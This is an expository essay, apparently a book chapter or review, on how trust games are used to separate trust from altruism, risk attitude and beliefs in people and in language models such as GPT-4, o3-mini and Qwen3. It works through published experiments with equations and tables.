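By Cox's standard, $0.60 of the $6.90 GPT-4 sent was trust. The other $6.30 would be better described as generosity, although a fixed habit of giving would produce the same result. As Xie and colleagues emphasize, GPT-4 sent significantly more in the trust game, as people do, but the human difference was four times as large.

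Their test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.05, which implies a 95% range for GPT-4's difference of roughly −$0.1 to $1.3. The same calculation for Cox's 2004 study gives $0.4 to $4.4, so that study alone can't establish how far GPT-4 is from people. The two other human studies found similar shares, which makes the contrast more convincing. For five of the nine models compared, the two amounts were statistically indistinguishable.

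The dictator prompt omits the clause about returning money but never tells GPT-4 that a return is impossible. If GPT-4 recognized the setup as a trust game, it might still have expected money back.

The partner's starting money also differed. In Cox's experiment both players had $10, so any gift put the partner ahead. In the prompts only the trustor receives $10, so a dictator who wants equal payoffs should give $2.50. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because an average gift of $6.30 leaves the giver with $3.70 and the partner with $18.90. The students in three countries also played with partners who didn't receive the trustor's endowment, and they sent only 53% as much when the partner couldn't return anything.

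The personas are a bigger problem. The published examples include a pediatrician with a "compassionate and caring nature" and a chef with an "outgoing and warm personality". GPT-4 may have given generously because such characters would, in which case the experiment measured how it portrays kind people.

### The risk and lottery results

For the games with stated odds, Xie and colleagues offered the bet at ten probabilities of a good outcome, from 0.1 to 1.0, and recorded the share of personas that accepted. They did not ask for a minimum acceptable probability because they thought the models would struggle with the concept. GPT-4's acceptance rate rose with the odds, following a curve fairly close to the human one, while Vicuna-13b's showed no similar trend.

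GPT-4 was therefore not simply agreeing to trust regardless of what the prompt said. But accepting more often as the odds improved doesn't reveal its risk attitude, since an altruist and a gambler would both do so. The result is also surprising given the dictator game, where removing the return altogether barely changed GPT-4's behavior. Perhaps GPT-4 responded to odds when the prompt stated them as a number, but made little use of its own guess about the partner when the prompt gave none.

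The lottery games copied the Cornell experiment, with a 46% chance of success. GPT-4 trusted the partner in 72% of cases and took the plain gamble in 21%, compared with 54% and 29% for people. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to a "prosocial preference", meaning an inclination to trust other people in social situations.

Concern for the partner's payoff could explain both this result and the Cornell result. In the dictator game, GPT-4 gave up $6.30 so that its partner would get $18.90. An agent willing to pay one dollar to give someone three should readily trust the partner here, even if it has no special liking for trusting people, because trusting costs it 40 cents on average and gives the partner $15.40.

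### Stated reasons as evidence

Xie and colleagues also asked each model to write out its beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding. They argue that if the amount follows sensibly from this text, the model did not choose it at random. This is partly reasonable, because a cautious explanation came before a $5 transfer and an enthusiastic one before a $10 transfer. But the researchers selected these examples, and ruling out random choice would still leave other rival explanations.

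The explanations are much weaker evidence about motive. The persona that sent all $10 wrote of wanting to "add what I can to someone else's life", which fits altruism at least as well as trust. In another comparison, GPT-4 wrote about "putting faith in people" in the trust game and about fairness and kindness in the dictator game. Xie and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that GPT-4 expected a return in the trust game. But if it had sent money because it expected a return, removing that possibility should have reduced the transfer by far more than 9%.

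*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects to this use of reasoning text because earlier research found it to be an unreliable guide to models' decisions. Researchers can use the dictator game to check a model's stated reason by seeing whether the amount it gives changes when that reason no longer applies.

A matching dictator game would also have helped with the rest of the 2024 study. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than usual when the prompt described the partner as a woman and $0.21 less when it described a man. Most models sent more to humans than to AI agents. Telling a model that it must not trust the other player usually lowered the amount it sent, by $1.26 for the older text-davinci-003. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its average by only $0.02. Xie and colleagues describe all these as changes in trust, but without that control, the extra money for women could equally reflect kindness.

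In the repeated game, at least 87% of the 16 GPT-4 pairs showed each of three patterns common among people: returns that exceed the amount sent, a stable ratio between the two, and few sudden changes. For GPT-3.5 pairs, the share ranged from 44% to 63%, depending on the pattern. Two players would also show all three patterns if one sent $5 and the other returned $7 in every round, without either considering the other.

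### Reasoning models and assigned goals

Newer models can behave very differently from GPT-4. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play ten rounds as trustor with a computer program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled amount. They gave each model the program's average return in earlier rounds and told it to be profit-maximizing, helpful or risk-seeking.

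The average amount sent per round can be calculated from the reported profits. A trustor who sends *s* ends the round with 10 − *s* if the program returns nothing and 10 + 2*s* if it returns everything. The table gives the approximate amounts sent.

| Assigned goal | Program returns | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 0% | $0.7 | $0.0 | $0.0 |
| Maximize profit | 100% | $6.3 | $0.0 | $1.0 |
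| Be helpful | 0% | $0.8 | $0.4 | $0.8 |
| Be helpful | 100% | $8.5 | $6.9 | $9.4 |
| Seek risk | 0% | $4.3 | $8.7 | $10.0 |
| Seek risk | 100% | $9.7 | $9.6 | $10.0 |

When told to maximize profit, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini sent almost nothing, even to a program that would have tripled their money. DeepSeek-R1 tried small amounts first and sent more when money came back. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan call the OpenAI result a collapse of trust. In a published excerpt, o1-mini treated the game as a single round and reasoned that a selfish receiver would keep everything. Its low transfers thus reflected both a pessimistic belief and the selfish goal the prompt had assigned.

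The same two models sent most of their money to the generous program when told to be helpful. Under the risk-seeking goal, o3-mini sent all $10 in every round to a program that never returned any money. A single trust score for o3-mini would therefore mostly reflect the goal in its prompt.

The experiment had no dictator game, but playing with the program that returns nothing is similar. Under the helpful goal, o3-mini sent that program less than a tenth of what it sent to the generous program. This is nearly the reverse of GPT-4's result, and suggests that o3-mini was mainly responding to returns. The comparison is imperfect because o3-mini may have sent less to punish a partner that could have returned money but didn't, a motive that wouldn't apply in a dictator game.

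### The 2024 games on later models

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) reused the trust and dictator games of Xie and colleagues on newer open models. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of synthetic documents about how people use AI. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them.

With no record of the partner's past behavior, the copies trained on helpful users expected larger returns in the trust game and sent more to people. They also gave more on average to an AI user in the dictator game, where the recipient can't give anything back, although results varied considerably among copies trained on exploitative users. The training appears to have changed generosity as well as expectations, so expected returns can't explain all of the difference in the trust game.

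Another comparison supports this. After seeing an AI user make ten generous exchanges, the copies trained on helpful users and those trained on exploitative users both expected about $15 back if they sent $10. But the copies trained on helpful users sent about $8.6, and the others sent $3.7.

Kumar and colleagues also replaced the partner's decision with a random device, while another participant still received whatever the device did not return. The copies trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person with a record of returning little, but $7.19 to a device with the same record. Generosity toward the recipient can't explain the gap, because someone received the unreturned money in both cases. It looks more like betrayal aversion or a wish to punish. A second model, OLMo, showed a smaller gap, sending $1.5 to the person and $3.5 to the device.

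Current models also differ too much for a researcher to rely on dictator results from people or from another model. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), none of the twelve models tested matched the human average for dictator giving. In a repeated trust game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), GPT-4o mini invested 39% of its money and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite invested 1%. Without a dictator game for each model, a researcher cannot tell whether that difference comes from expectations, generosity or both.

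### What the subtraction can't separate

A small difference between the two games can have several causes. An altruist may send $5 in both, and so may an agent that always splits its starting money in half. An agent that gives all $10 as a dictator can't send more as a trustor, so its measured trust is zero even if it is certain of a return.

Changing the multiplier only partly separates altruism from habit. Ashraf and colleagues' participants gave 25 units on average in an ordinary dictator game and 24 when the experimenter tripled the gift. Sixteen percent gave the same positive amount in both games, which could be habit, but some altruists would do this too. If an agent with 10 units gives *s* to maximize ln(10 − *s*) + *b* ln(*ms*), where *m* is the multiplier and *b* is its concern for the partner, its best gift is 10*b*/(1 + *b*), which doesn't depend on *m*. A multiplier of zero is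 a better test because the gift then disappears and helps nobody.

A large difference is easier to interpret, but it still combines expectations with risk attitude, because the dictator game removes the risk along with the return. Take a selfish trustor, who gives nothing as a dictator, so that its whole transfer counts as trust. It believes that the partner will return half of the tripled amount with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Sending *s* leaves it with 10 + 0.5*s* or 10 − *s*. With a risk aversion of *r* = 1, it maximizes

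*p* ln(10 + 0.5*s*) + (1 − *p*) ln(10 − *s*), which gives *s* = 30*p* − 20 when *p* is at least 2/3.

At *p* = 0.80 this agent sends $4. With the same belief, a risk-neutral agent sends all $10, and one with *r* = 2 sends about $2.20. By the subtraction, these three agents would appear to differ greatly in trust, although they expect the same of their partner. The agent with *r* = 2 would also send $4 if it put the chance at 0.89, giving the same result as the less cautious agent with the lower expectation.

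## Measuring risk attitude separately and controlling for it

Researchers most often separate a trustor's risk attitude from its expectations by measuring risk attitude on its own. They give each participant some lottery choices and enter the result in a regression, a formula that predicts the amount sent from several measurements. The coefficient on each measurement estimates how the amount sent changes with it while the others stay the same. If altruistic people still send more after this control, and the risk measure is good, the reason can't be that they are also more willing to take risks.

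### The price list

Many of these studies use a task from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Participants see ten rows and choose one of two lotteries in each. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is 10% for both options in the first row and rises by ten percentage points per row until it reaches 100%.

In the fifth row the chance is 50%. Option A is then worth $1.80 on average and option B about $1.98, so a risk-neutral person picks B. For someone with a relative risk aversion of *r* = 0.5, the value of a payoff is proportional to its square root, and the comparison is

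A: 0.5√2.00 + 0.5√1.60 = 1.34, B: 0.5√3.85 + 0.5√0.10 = 1.14.

This person picks A, picks it again in the sixth row, and switches to B in the seventh. A researcher who sees six safe choices can infer that *r* is between 0.41 and 0.68. Four safe choices imply a value between −0.15 and 0.15, which includes risk neutrality.

About two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants made more than four safe choices. When the experimenters multiplied the payoffs by 20 and paid them in cash, the share rose to about four fifths. When the larger payoffs were only hypothetical, choices did not change significantly. An agent with constant relative risk aversion would have chosen the same way at every scale, so a single *r* doesn't describe people's choices across different stakes. People's choices about large hypothetical payoffs also did not show how they would treat large real ones, which is a reason for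 caution in research on language models, whose payoffs are nearly always imaginary.

### Lottery choices and trust

People see trusting as risky. When Dunning and coauthors asked participants which words they associated with a trust game, 72.5% chose "risk" and 61% chose "trust". It is much less clear that cautious people trust less.

Eckel and Wilson (2004), in *Is trust a risky decision?*, tested this with 232 students, half of them trustors. Each trustor could keep $10 in laboratory money, worth $5, or lend it to a partner at another university. The loan doubled, and the partner chose how to divide the result. The students also completed the price list, a 40-question survey about thrill-seeking, and a card gamble. In the gamble, they chose between a sure $10 and a lottery with the same average, whose payoffs of $0 to $20 imitated typical returns in trust games.

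None of the three measures predicted trust. Their correlations with the decision to lend were 0.06 for the price list, 0.07 for the survey and 0.02 for the card gamble. But 82% of trustors made the loan and only 21 people refused, so there was little variation to explain. In a sample of this size, a measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.12 to 0.24. Many trustors also doubted that their partner was real, including 58% of those who had received a few facts about the partner but no photograph.

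The price list did not predict choices in the card gamble either. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010) pointed out in *Distinguishing trust from risk* that if a measure can't predict choices in a gamble, we learn little about trust from its failure to predict trust. They therefore checked whether the price list predicted investment when a computer played the trustee. In Mannheim, 204 trustors could invest up to 10 units, which the experimenters tripled. For some trustors a person decided how much to return, and for others a computer drew the return from the results of an earlier trust experiment. The table pools the two human versions of the game, and separately the two computer versions, and gives the share of trustors who invested at least 4 units.

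| Result on the price list | A computer decides | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 61% | 61% |
| Risk-neutral | 67% | 71% |
| Risk-seeking | 92% | 70% |

Houser and colleagues conclude that trust is not closely connected to risk attitude, but their data support this only weakly. The gap between risk-seeking and risk-averse trustors was 32 percentage points with a computer and 9 with a person. That 23-point difference has a standard error of about 16, so chance could easily have produced it. The pattern also appeared only after the researchers sorted people into three types. The simple correlation between choices on the price list and investment was close to zero, even with the computer.

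Chetty (2017), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Risk-Trust Confound*, repeated the design with 202 students in Cape Town and reached the opposite conclusion. The students made 40 lottery choices instead of ten, and the analysis allowed for occasional mistakes. Risk attitude was related to the amount sent both when a person decided the return and when a computer did. Across the whole sample, trustors who sent everything had an estimated risk aversion about 0.19 lower than those who sent nothing. This difference is small, less than the range of *r* that one additional safe choice covers on Holt and Laury's list.

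*Are risk-tolerant individuals more trustful?* (Montoya Herrera and Willinger, 2025) lists four studies that report a positive link between risk tolerance and trust, eight that found none, and one with mixed results. One of the four is *The trust game does not (only) measure trust* (Chetty, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2021).

### Risk tasks that resemble the trust game

Several of the positive results come from risk tasks that closely resemble the trust measure. In Paraguay, Schechter gave 188 villagers 8,000 guaraníes and let them bet any of five amounts on the roll of a die. A one lost the whole bet, a six returned two and a half times the bet, and the average return was 125% of the bet. The villagers then played a trust game with the same starting money and the same five amounts. Each additional 1,000 guaraníes bet on the die was associated with 277 more sent to the partner.

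Men sent 578 guaraníes more than women with similar backgrounds, but only 362 more after Schechter controlled for the bet. Men bet 778 more, and 0.277 × 778 is about 216, the amount by which the gap shrank. Because the remaining 362 was not statistically significant, Schechter attributed the whole gender difference to risk attitude. But the control removed only 37% of the gap, and the estimate of the remaining gap was too imprecise to show whether it was zero.

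All participants in the Paraguay study played the die game first, and 40% chose exactly the same amount in both games. Some may have repeated their first choice, or may have come to see the trust game as another bet. Schechter found that the amount people bet in the die game did not predict how much they returned as trustees, so the bet is unlikely to have measured generosity. This finding doesn't rule out that people repeated their first choice.

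Fairley, Sanfey and colleagues (2014), in *Trust and risk revisited*, measured risk attitude inside a trust game. They assigned each of 92 students four possible trustees, one of whom would become the student's partner. The students said how many of their 10 tokens they would send if none, one, two, three or all four of the trustees were trustworthy, so they knew the odds in each case. The risk attitude estimated from these five answers had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the amount sent in an ordinary trust game. Risk attitude measured with the price list had a rank correlation of 0.11 with that amount, which was not significant, and the two risk measures were unrelated to each other.

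However, this measure probably includes social motives. A trustworthy partner returned half of the tripled amount, so a selfish person who dislikes risk should send nothing unless the chance of a trustworthy partner is above 2/3. Yet the students sent 1.0 tokens on average when none of the four partners was trustworthy, 1.8 when one was and 3.5 when two were. Kindness toward the partner would explain this, and the same kindness would raise transfers in the ordinary trust game. Controlling for this measure may therefore remove part of the social preference along with the risk attitude.

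Montoya Herrera and Willinger found a similar pattern in surveys. They measured trust and risk tolerance in four ways each in a representative sample of more than 1,100 French adults. Nine of the 16 pairings showed a significant positive link. People's own ratings of their risk tolerance predicted their answers about trust better than a paid investment task did. Risk attitude may differ from one setting to another, in which case the right control is a risk task similar to the cooperation task. But a link between two sets of ratings could also arise because some people tend to give high ratings on every scale.

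### What a noisy control leaves behind

Random error in the risk measure can hide a real link between risk attitude and trust. If the true correlation is 0.3, and half of the variation in each measure is error, the observed correlation is only 0.15. Fairley and colleagues found an ordinary correlation of 0.15 between the price list and the amount sent, and with 92 students they could not distinguish it from zero.

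Error in the control can also make one variable appear to affect another when it doesn't. Suppose trust depends only on risk tolerance, the willingness to take risks. Warmth, measured by a questionnaire, has no effect on trust but has a correlation of 0.5 with risk tolerance. All three variables have a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher predicts trust from warmth alone, the coefficient is 0.50, but only because warmer people tend to have higher risk tolerance.

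A perfect measure of risk tolerance would reduce that coefficient to zero. A real measure has some **reliability**, the share of its variation that comes from the trait and not from error. With a correlation of *ρ* between warmth and risk tolerance, and a reliability of *λ*, the false coefficient on warmth is

*ρ*(1 − *λ*) / (1 − *λρ*²).

For *ρ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.5 this is 0.25/0.875, or about 0.29. The noisy measure captures only part of risk tolerance, so the regression attributes some of the rest to warmth. The researcher would report that warm people trust more even after controlling for risk attitude. With 200 participants the standard error would be about 0.05, so this false result would be highly statistically significant. A larger sample would reduce the standard error without removing the bias.

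One remedy is to measure risk attitude several times and average the results. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out.

| Measurements averaged | Reliability | False coefficient on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

Another remedy needs only two measurements. An **instrumental variable** is one that is related to the true risk attitude but not to the error in the first measurement, and that affects trust only through risk attitude. A second lottery task can serve if its errors are independent of the first one's. The researcher still uses the first task as the control, but chooses the coefficients so that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with warmth and with the second task. If *b* is the coefficient on warmth and *c* the coefficient on risk tolerance, the example gives two equations:

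*b* + 0.5*c* = 0.5 and 0.5*b* + *c* = 1.

The solution is *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, which are the true values. The method fails if the two tasks have little in common. Eckel and Wilson's price list and card gamble correlated at −0.08, so neither could have served as an instrument for the other. Averaging them would not have helped much either, because they may not have measured the same thing.

Schechter suggested using recent misfortunes, such as the death of a cow or an illness in the family, as instruments because they should affect a villager's risk aversion but not their trust. That assumption is questionable because a family that has just lost a cow also has less money to send and has learned whether its neighbors help people in trouble.

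### Risk attitudes of language models

The same control would work for language models only if their risk attitude carries over from one task to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min et al., 2026) reports that for most models it does. Sun and colleagues tested 100 people and six models from 2025 on three tasks: steering a drone in wind, deciding how urgently patients need care, and choosing investments. In each task, participants saw evidence, rated the danger, and picked one of several actions ranging from cautious to bold. Sun and colleagues defined risk attitude as the average boldness of a participant's actions across all levels of perceived danger. This distinguishes an agent that acts boldly because it sees little danger from one that sees the danger and acts boldly anyway.

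Most models acted very consistently. When danger ratings were similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common action 99.7% of the time on average, and Grok 4, the least consistent model, did so 80% of the time. Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement among the tasks once they exclude Grok 4, but excluding a model after seeing the results overstates the agreement. With all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the other two was only 0.33.

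These tasks also measure something broader than a preference between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds. A model that cautiously treats a patient as urgent may do so out of concern for the patient. A researcher who used scores from these tasks to control for risk attitude in a study of altruism would then also be controlling for some of the altruism.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, found much less consistency when they changed the structure of a single gamble. They tested 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average winnings, because the prize doubles as its probability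 halves. The average is therefore infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play.

Most models also seemed cautious. At the setting that allowed more random variation in answers, 26 of the 28 gave a finite bid, and the median was $10. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the average winnings to $21. A player should never pay more for this version, since it only removes the largest prizes. But 26 of the 28 models now bid the average winnings, so at least 12 must have offered $10 or less for the unlimited game and about twice as much for the limited one.

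No fixed level of risk aversion explains both answers. An agent with *r* = 0.22 would value the unlimited game at about $10 and the 20-toss game at about $9.60, but a bid of $21 for the 20-toss game implies that *r* is zero. The models may have given a typical human answer to the original game and calculated the expected value when the limit made that possible.

Bids also changed a lot when the prompt said that the player had $100 or $10,000. Huang and colleagues classified 13 of the 28 models as bidding nearly all of that amount. Additional training to follow instructions lowered bids in about half of the comparisons, but usually didn't change the pattern of responses across versions. Most of the models had their reasoning mode turned off and had to answer with only a number, so they might be more consistent if they could work through the problem first.

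### Errors that resampling leaves in place

Repeated measurement is easy with a language model because a researcher can ask it the same question thousands of times. This removes random variation between answers, but not error caused by the form of the question, which is the same every time. Huang and colleagues asked each question 10 or 30 times and used the median. More repetitions would have made the median for each version of the game more precise, but would not have shown which version, if either, reveals the model's risk attitude.

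In the warmth example, suppose a researcher compares many models using a risk measure that again has a reliability of 0.5, but half of its error now comes from the wording of the task and the other half is random. Repeating one task 30 times reduces the false coefficient on warmth from 0.29 to 0.20, and further repetitions hardly reduce it. An instrumental variable from the same task also gives 0.20, because both measurements share the wording error. Using four tasks with independent wording errors, each repeated 30 times, reduces the coefficient to 0.07. The tasks should therefore differ in format and subject, not just in a few words. Grok 4 was the boldest of the six models in the drone task but the most cautious in the other two tasks, and repeating the drone task alone would not have revealed this.

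A regression also needs agents that differ in risk attitude, and a thousand resampled answers from one model still come from one agent. A study of 28 models has at most 28 independent cases, and fewer if some come from the same developer and share much of their training. With 28 cases, an observed correlation of 0.3 between risk tolerance and trust is compatible with a true value from −0.08 to 0.61.

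For a single model, it is more useful to test whether a risk attitude estimated from one gamble predicts its choices in another. The cautious agent in the worked example (*r* = 2) has a threshold of 0.43, which rises to 0.92 when the lower payoff falls from 8 to 2. A model that matches the first threshold but accepts the second gamble at 0.60 doesn't have constant relative risk aversion of 2, so adjusting its trust-game behavior for that risk attitude would be misleading.

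## Finding out what the agent expects of its partner

A researcher who knows exactly how an agent treats risk still can't tell from its choices whether it trusts its partner because it expects honesty or because it likes to see the partner gain. Manski concluded that research on such decisions "cannot prosper on choice data alone". Economists therefore ask people for their beliefs, pay them for accurate answers, or control what they expect.

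### Two agents that always choose alike

In the worked example, two risk-neutral trustors with different motives and beliefs both trust. One is selfish and optimistic, and puts the chance that its partner is honest at 0.40. The other is kind and pessimistic. It values each of its partner's points at 0.2 of one of its own points, and puts the chance of honesty at only 0.10.

Changing the amounts may not help to tell them apart. Suppose that keeping pays both players the same, honored trust pays each of them *H*, and a dishonest partner takes a larger share of the same total, leaving the trustor with *L* and the partner with 2*H* − *L*. An agent with concern *a* for its partner and belief *q* then chooses exactly like a selfish agent whose belief is

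*q* + (1 − *q*) × 2*a*/(1 + *a*).

For the kind agent this is 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.40. The two agents make the same choice in every game of this form, so no number of these games would distinguish them. The partner gains whatever the trustor loses, which makes betrayal matter less to the kind agent, just as if a third of the dishonest partners were honest. A dictator game would distinguish the two agents, and so would asking them for the probability, if they answered truthfully.

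Assuming an agent's beliefs instead of measuring them can lead to serious mistakes. Economists had tried to infer from schooling choices how much young people care about their future earnings, so they had to assume how young people forecast those earnings. Manski showed that if young people ignore their own ability when they make these forecasts, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

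### Asking for a probability

Simple questions can work well with people. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) had a representative sample of Dutch adults play the ultimatum game for 10 euros. The 377 proposers chose among eight offers, then estimated how many people out of 100 would accept or reject each one. They were not paid for accuracy, and they answered after choosing so that the questions could not influence their choice.

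The average forecasts differed substantially from the real acceptance rates. Even so, a statistical model that used the forecasts predicted the proposers' offers better than one that assumed correct expectations. It also closely predicted what a separate group gave in a dictator game, where beliefs about acceptance don't matter. This is good evidence that the method separated preferences from beliefs.

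Bellemare and colleagues also found that more optimistic proposers had a weaker dislike of ending up with less than the other player. Beliefs and preferences can therefore be correlated across people, and a researcher who accounts for only one will attribute part of the other's effect to it.

### Paying for accuracy

People lose no money by answering an unpaid question carelessly. Economists often address this with a scoring rule, a formula that bases a person's payment on the probability they report and what then happens. The quadratic scoring rule subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the error. For example, a person who reports a probability *q* that the partner is honest might receive 10 − 10(1 − *q*)² dollars if the partner is honest and 10 − 10*q*² if not. The table shows the payments, and their average for someone who believes the partner has a 0.8 chance of being honest.

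| Reported probability | Partner is honest | Partner is dishonest | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 0.7 | $9.10 | $5.10 | $8.30 |
| 0.6 | $8.40 | $6.40 | $8.00 |
| 0.5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

A risk-neutral person does best by reporting 0.8. Reporting 0.7 costs 10 cents on average but raises the lower payment by $1.50, which appeals to someone who dislikes risk. With relative risk aversion *r* = 1, the best report is about 0.70, and with *r* = 2 it is about 0.64. A researcher who treated these reports as beliefs would conclude that cautious people expect less honesty, even though all three people have the same belief.

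Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, corrected this by rewarding reports with a chance to win a single prize. Each dollar in the table becomes ten percentage points, so a report of 0.8 gives a 96% chance of the prize if the partner is honest and 36% if not. If the agent believes the partner is honest with probability 0.8, its overall chance is 84%, compared with 83% for a report of 0.7. Because the only outcomes are winning the prize or not, even a very cautious person should maximize the chance of winning. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed that people report more accurately under this rule than under the quadratic rule, where risk-averse people distort their answers.

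Explaining the lottery-paid rule to people makes their answers less accurate. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told participants the true probability that a computer had selected a red urn and then asked them to report it. Participants who saw how each report affected their chances of winning gave false answers more often than those who did not, and their errors tended toward one half. An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reported an error rate above 40%, with only 15% of participants always telling the truth.

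The weak penalty for small errors may explain this. Someone who is 99% sure of an outcome can report 89% instead. This raises their chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the outcome doesn't happen, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if it does. When Danz and colleagues offered people the same pairs of chances without asking for a belief, most didn't choose the best pair.

The trust game adds another difficulty, because the trustor has a stake in what it is predicting. Suppose a trustor with *r* = 1 has sent its money and will get $15 with probability 0.6 and $8 otherwise. If the lottery-paid rule also offers an $8 prize, the trustor values that prize more when its partner betrays it. Its best report is then about 0.48, although its real belief is 0.6. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this problem and cite a proof that no scoring rule can avoid it unless the experimenter fully knows the person's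 utility function. A common solution is to pay for only one randomly chosen decision, so that participants can't use the prediction as insurance.

Payment may not be worthwhile. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of an experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that complex payment rules do not always produce better data than simple unpaid questions. Danz and colleagues cite other studies in which paid answers were better, but their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular payment rules discourage truthful answers in practice.

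### Removing the effect of unknown odds

A person's bets on a partner also reflect their attitude to ambiguity. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018), in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, removed this effect with the matching probabilities described earlier, the known odds at which a person likes a lottery as much as a bet on the partner. They added a third option to the trust game, so the partner could choose (15, 15), (10, 18) or (8, 22). Students made 24 choices between bets on the partner and lotteries with known odds.

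The formula for the belief simplifies to

belief in honesty = 1/2 + (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (2(1 − insensitivity)),

where *m*₁ is the matching probability for a bet that the partner chooses the honest option and *m*₂ is the one for a bet that the partner doesn't. A general dislike of ambiguity lowers both by the same amount and cancels out. Insensitivity brings them closer together, and the division corrects for that.

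Suppose a student has matching probabilities of 0.46 for honesty and 0.34 for dishonesty, and an insensitivity of 0.4. The student's belief in honesty is then 0.5 + 0.12/1.2 = 0.60. Treating 0.46 as the belief would make the student look much more pessimistic.

In the experiment, 54% of the students trusted their partner, though only 22% chose the honest option as trustees. Beliefs mattered most. A one-standard-deviation increase in optimism raised the predicted chance of trusting by 26 percentage points for students with no insensitivity, but by only 15 points for those with an insensitivity of 0.34, who acted on their beliefs much less. A similar increase in ambiguity aversion lowered the chance by 8 points.

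The analysis did not include a measure of kindness. Students who chose the honest option as trustees also tended to expect it from others. Li and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to assume others are like them. If these students were also kinder as trustors, part of the 26 points is due to kindness, even if the study measured belief well.

### Changing what the agent expects

An experimenter can avoid this problem by controlling the belief, most simply by announcing the odds, as Fetchenhauer and Dunning did at Cornell. If participants accept the announced odds, differences in trust between them must come from something other than beliefs. But the announcement also removes the ambiguity, and the experimenter doesn't learn what participants would have expected if they hadn't been told the odds.

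If the partner is scripted to follow a fixed rule, the experimenter can calculate the best response. For example, the partner might return $5, or everything it received if that was less. A selfish trustor that knows this rule should send $2, which becomes $6 and brings back $5. Sending $8 would also bring back $5, so a trustor that knowingly sends $8 must have a reason other than its own earnings. Until the trustor knows the rule, its choices also depend on how quickly it learns.

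Another method is to shift people's beliefs slightly and see whether their behavior changes too. *Beliefs and actions in the trust game* (Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsaecker, 2014) reports an experiment in which a random process changed how much the trustee sent back, and the trustor learned of the change before deciding how much to send. The change served as an instrumental variable for the trustor's stated belief. Because it was random, kind and selfish trustors were equally likely to get a favorable change, so kindness couldn't produce a link between the change and the amount sent.

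The effect of beliefs on trust is the change in the amount sent divided by the change in the expected return. If a favorable change raises the expected return by $2 and the amount sent by $1, each extra dollar of expected return causes the trustor to send 50 cents more. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found a significant effect, which confirms that beliefs influence trust and aren't just correlated with it. The method assumes that the change affects trust only through the expected return. This assumption could fail if the extra money comes from the trustee's share, because a kind trustor might send a different amount when the trustee ends up with less.

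### A chain of a model's own answers

A language model's first answer about a partner may depend heavily on the examples or numbers in the prompt. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to recover a model's **prior**, what it expects before it sees any evidence. They used a chain in which each answer generates the evidence for the next question:

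1. The researchers choose a starting value for the share of money that trustees return, from 0.1 to 0.9.
2. A computer simulates five trust games in which trustors send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. Trustees receive $75 in total after tripling, and each of those dollars comes back with a probability equal to the current value.
3. The model sees the five results and predicts what share a trustee would return in a new game.
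4. That prediction becomes the new value, and the computer simulates five new games. The model sees only these, and the process continues for 30 rounds.

The starting value loses its influence over time because the model's prior affects every answer. Suppose the prior has an average of 0.40 and counts as much as 25 observed dollars, and each answer is three quarters evidence and one quarter prior. From a starting value of 0.90, the average answer falls to 0.78 after one round, 0.52 after five and 0.43 after ten.

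Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, which has an average return of 37%, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130 (zero would mean the two distributions were identical). Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 expected lower returns than people give. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had a prior with two peaks, as if they were switching between two views of human behavior. The human distribution comes from what trustees returned in earlier experiments, so a close match shows that a model's expectations are accurate but doesn't show that people share them.

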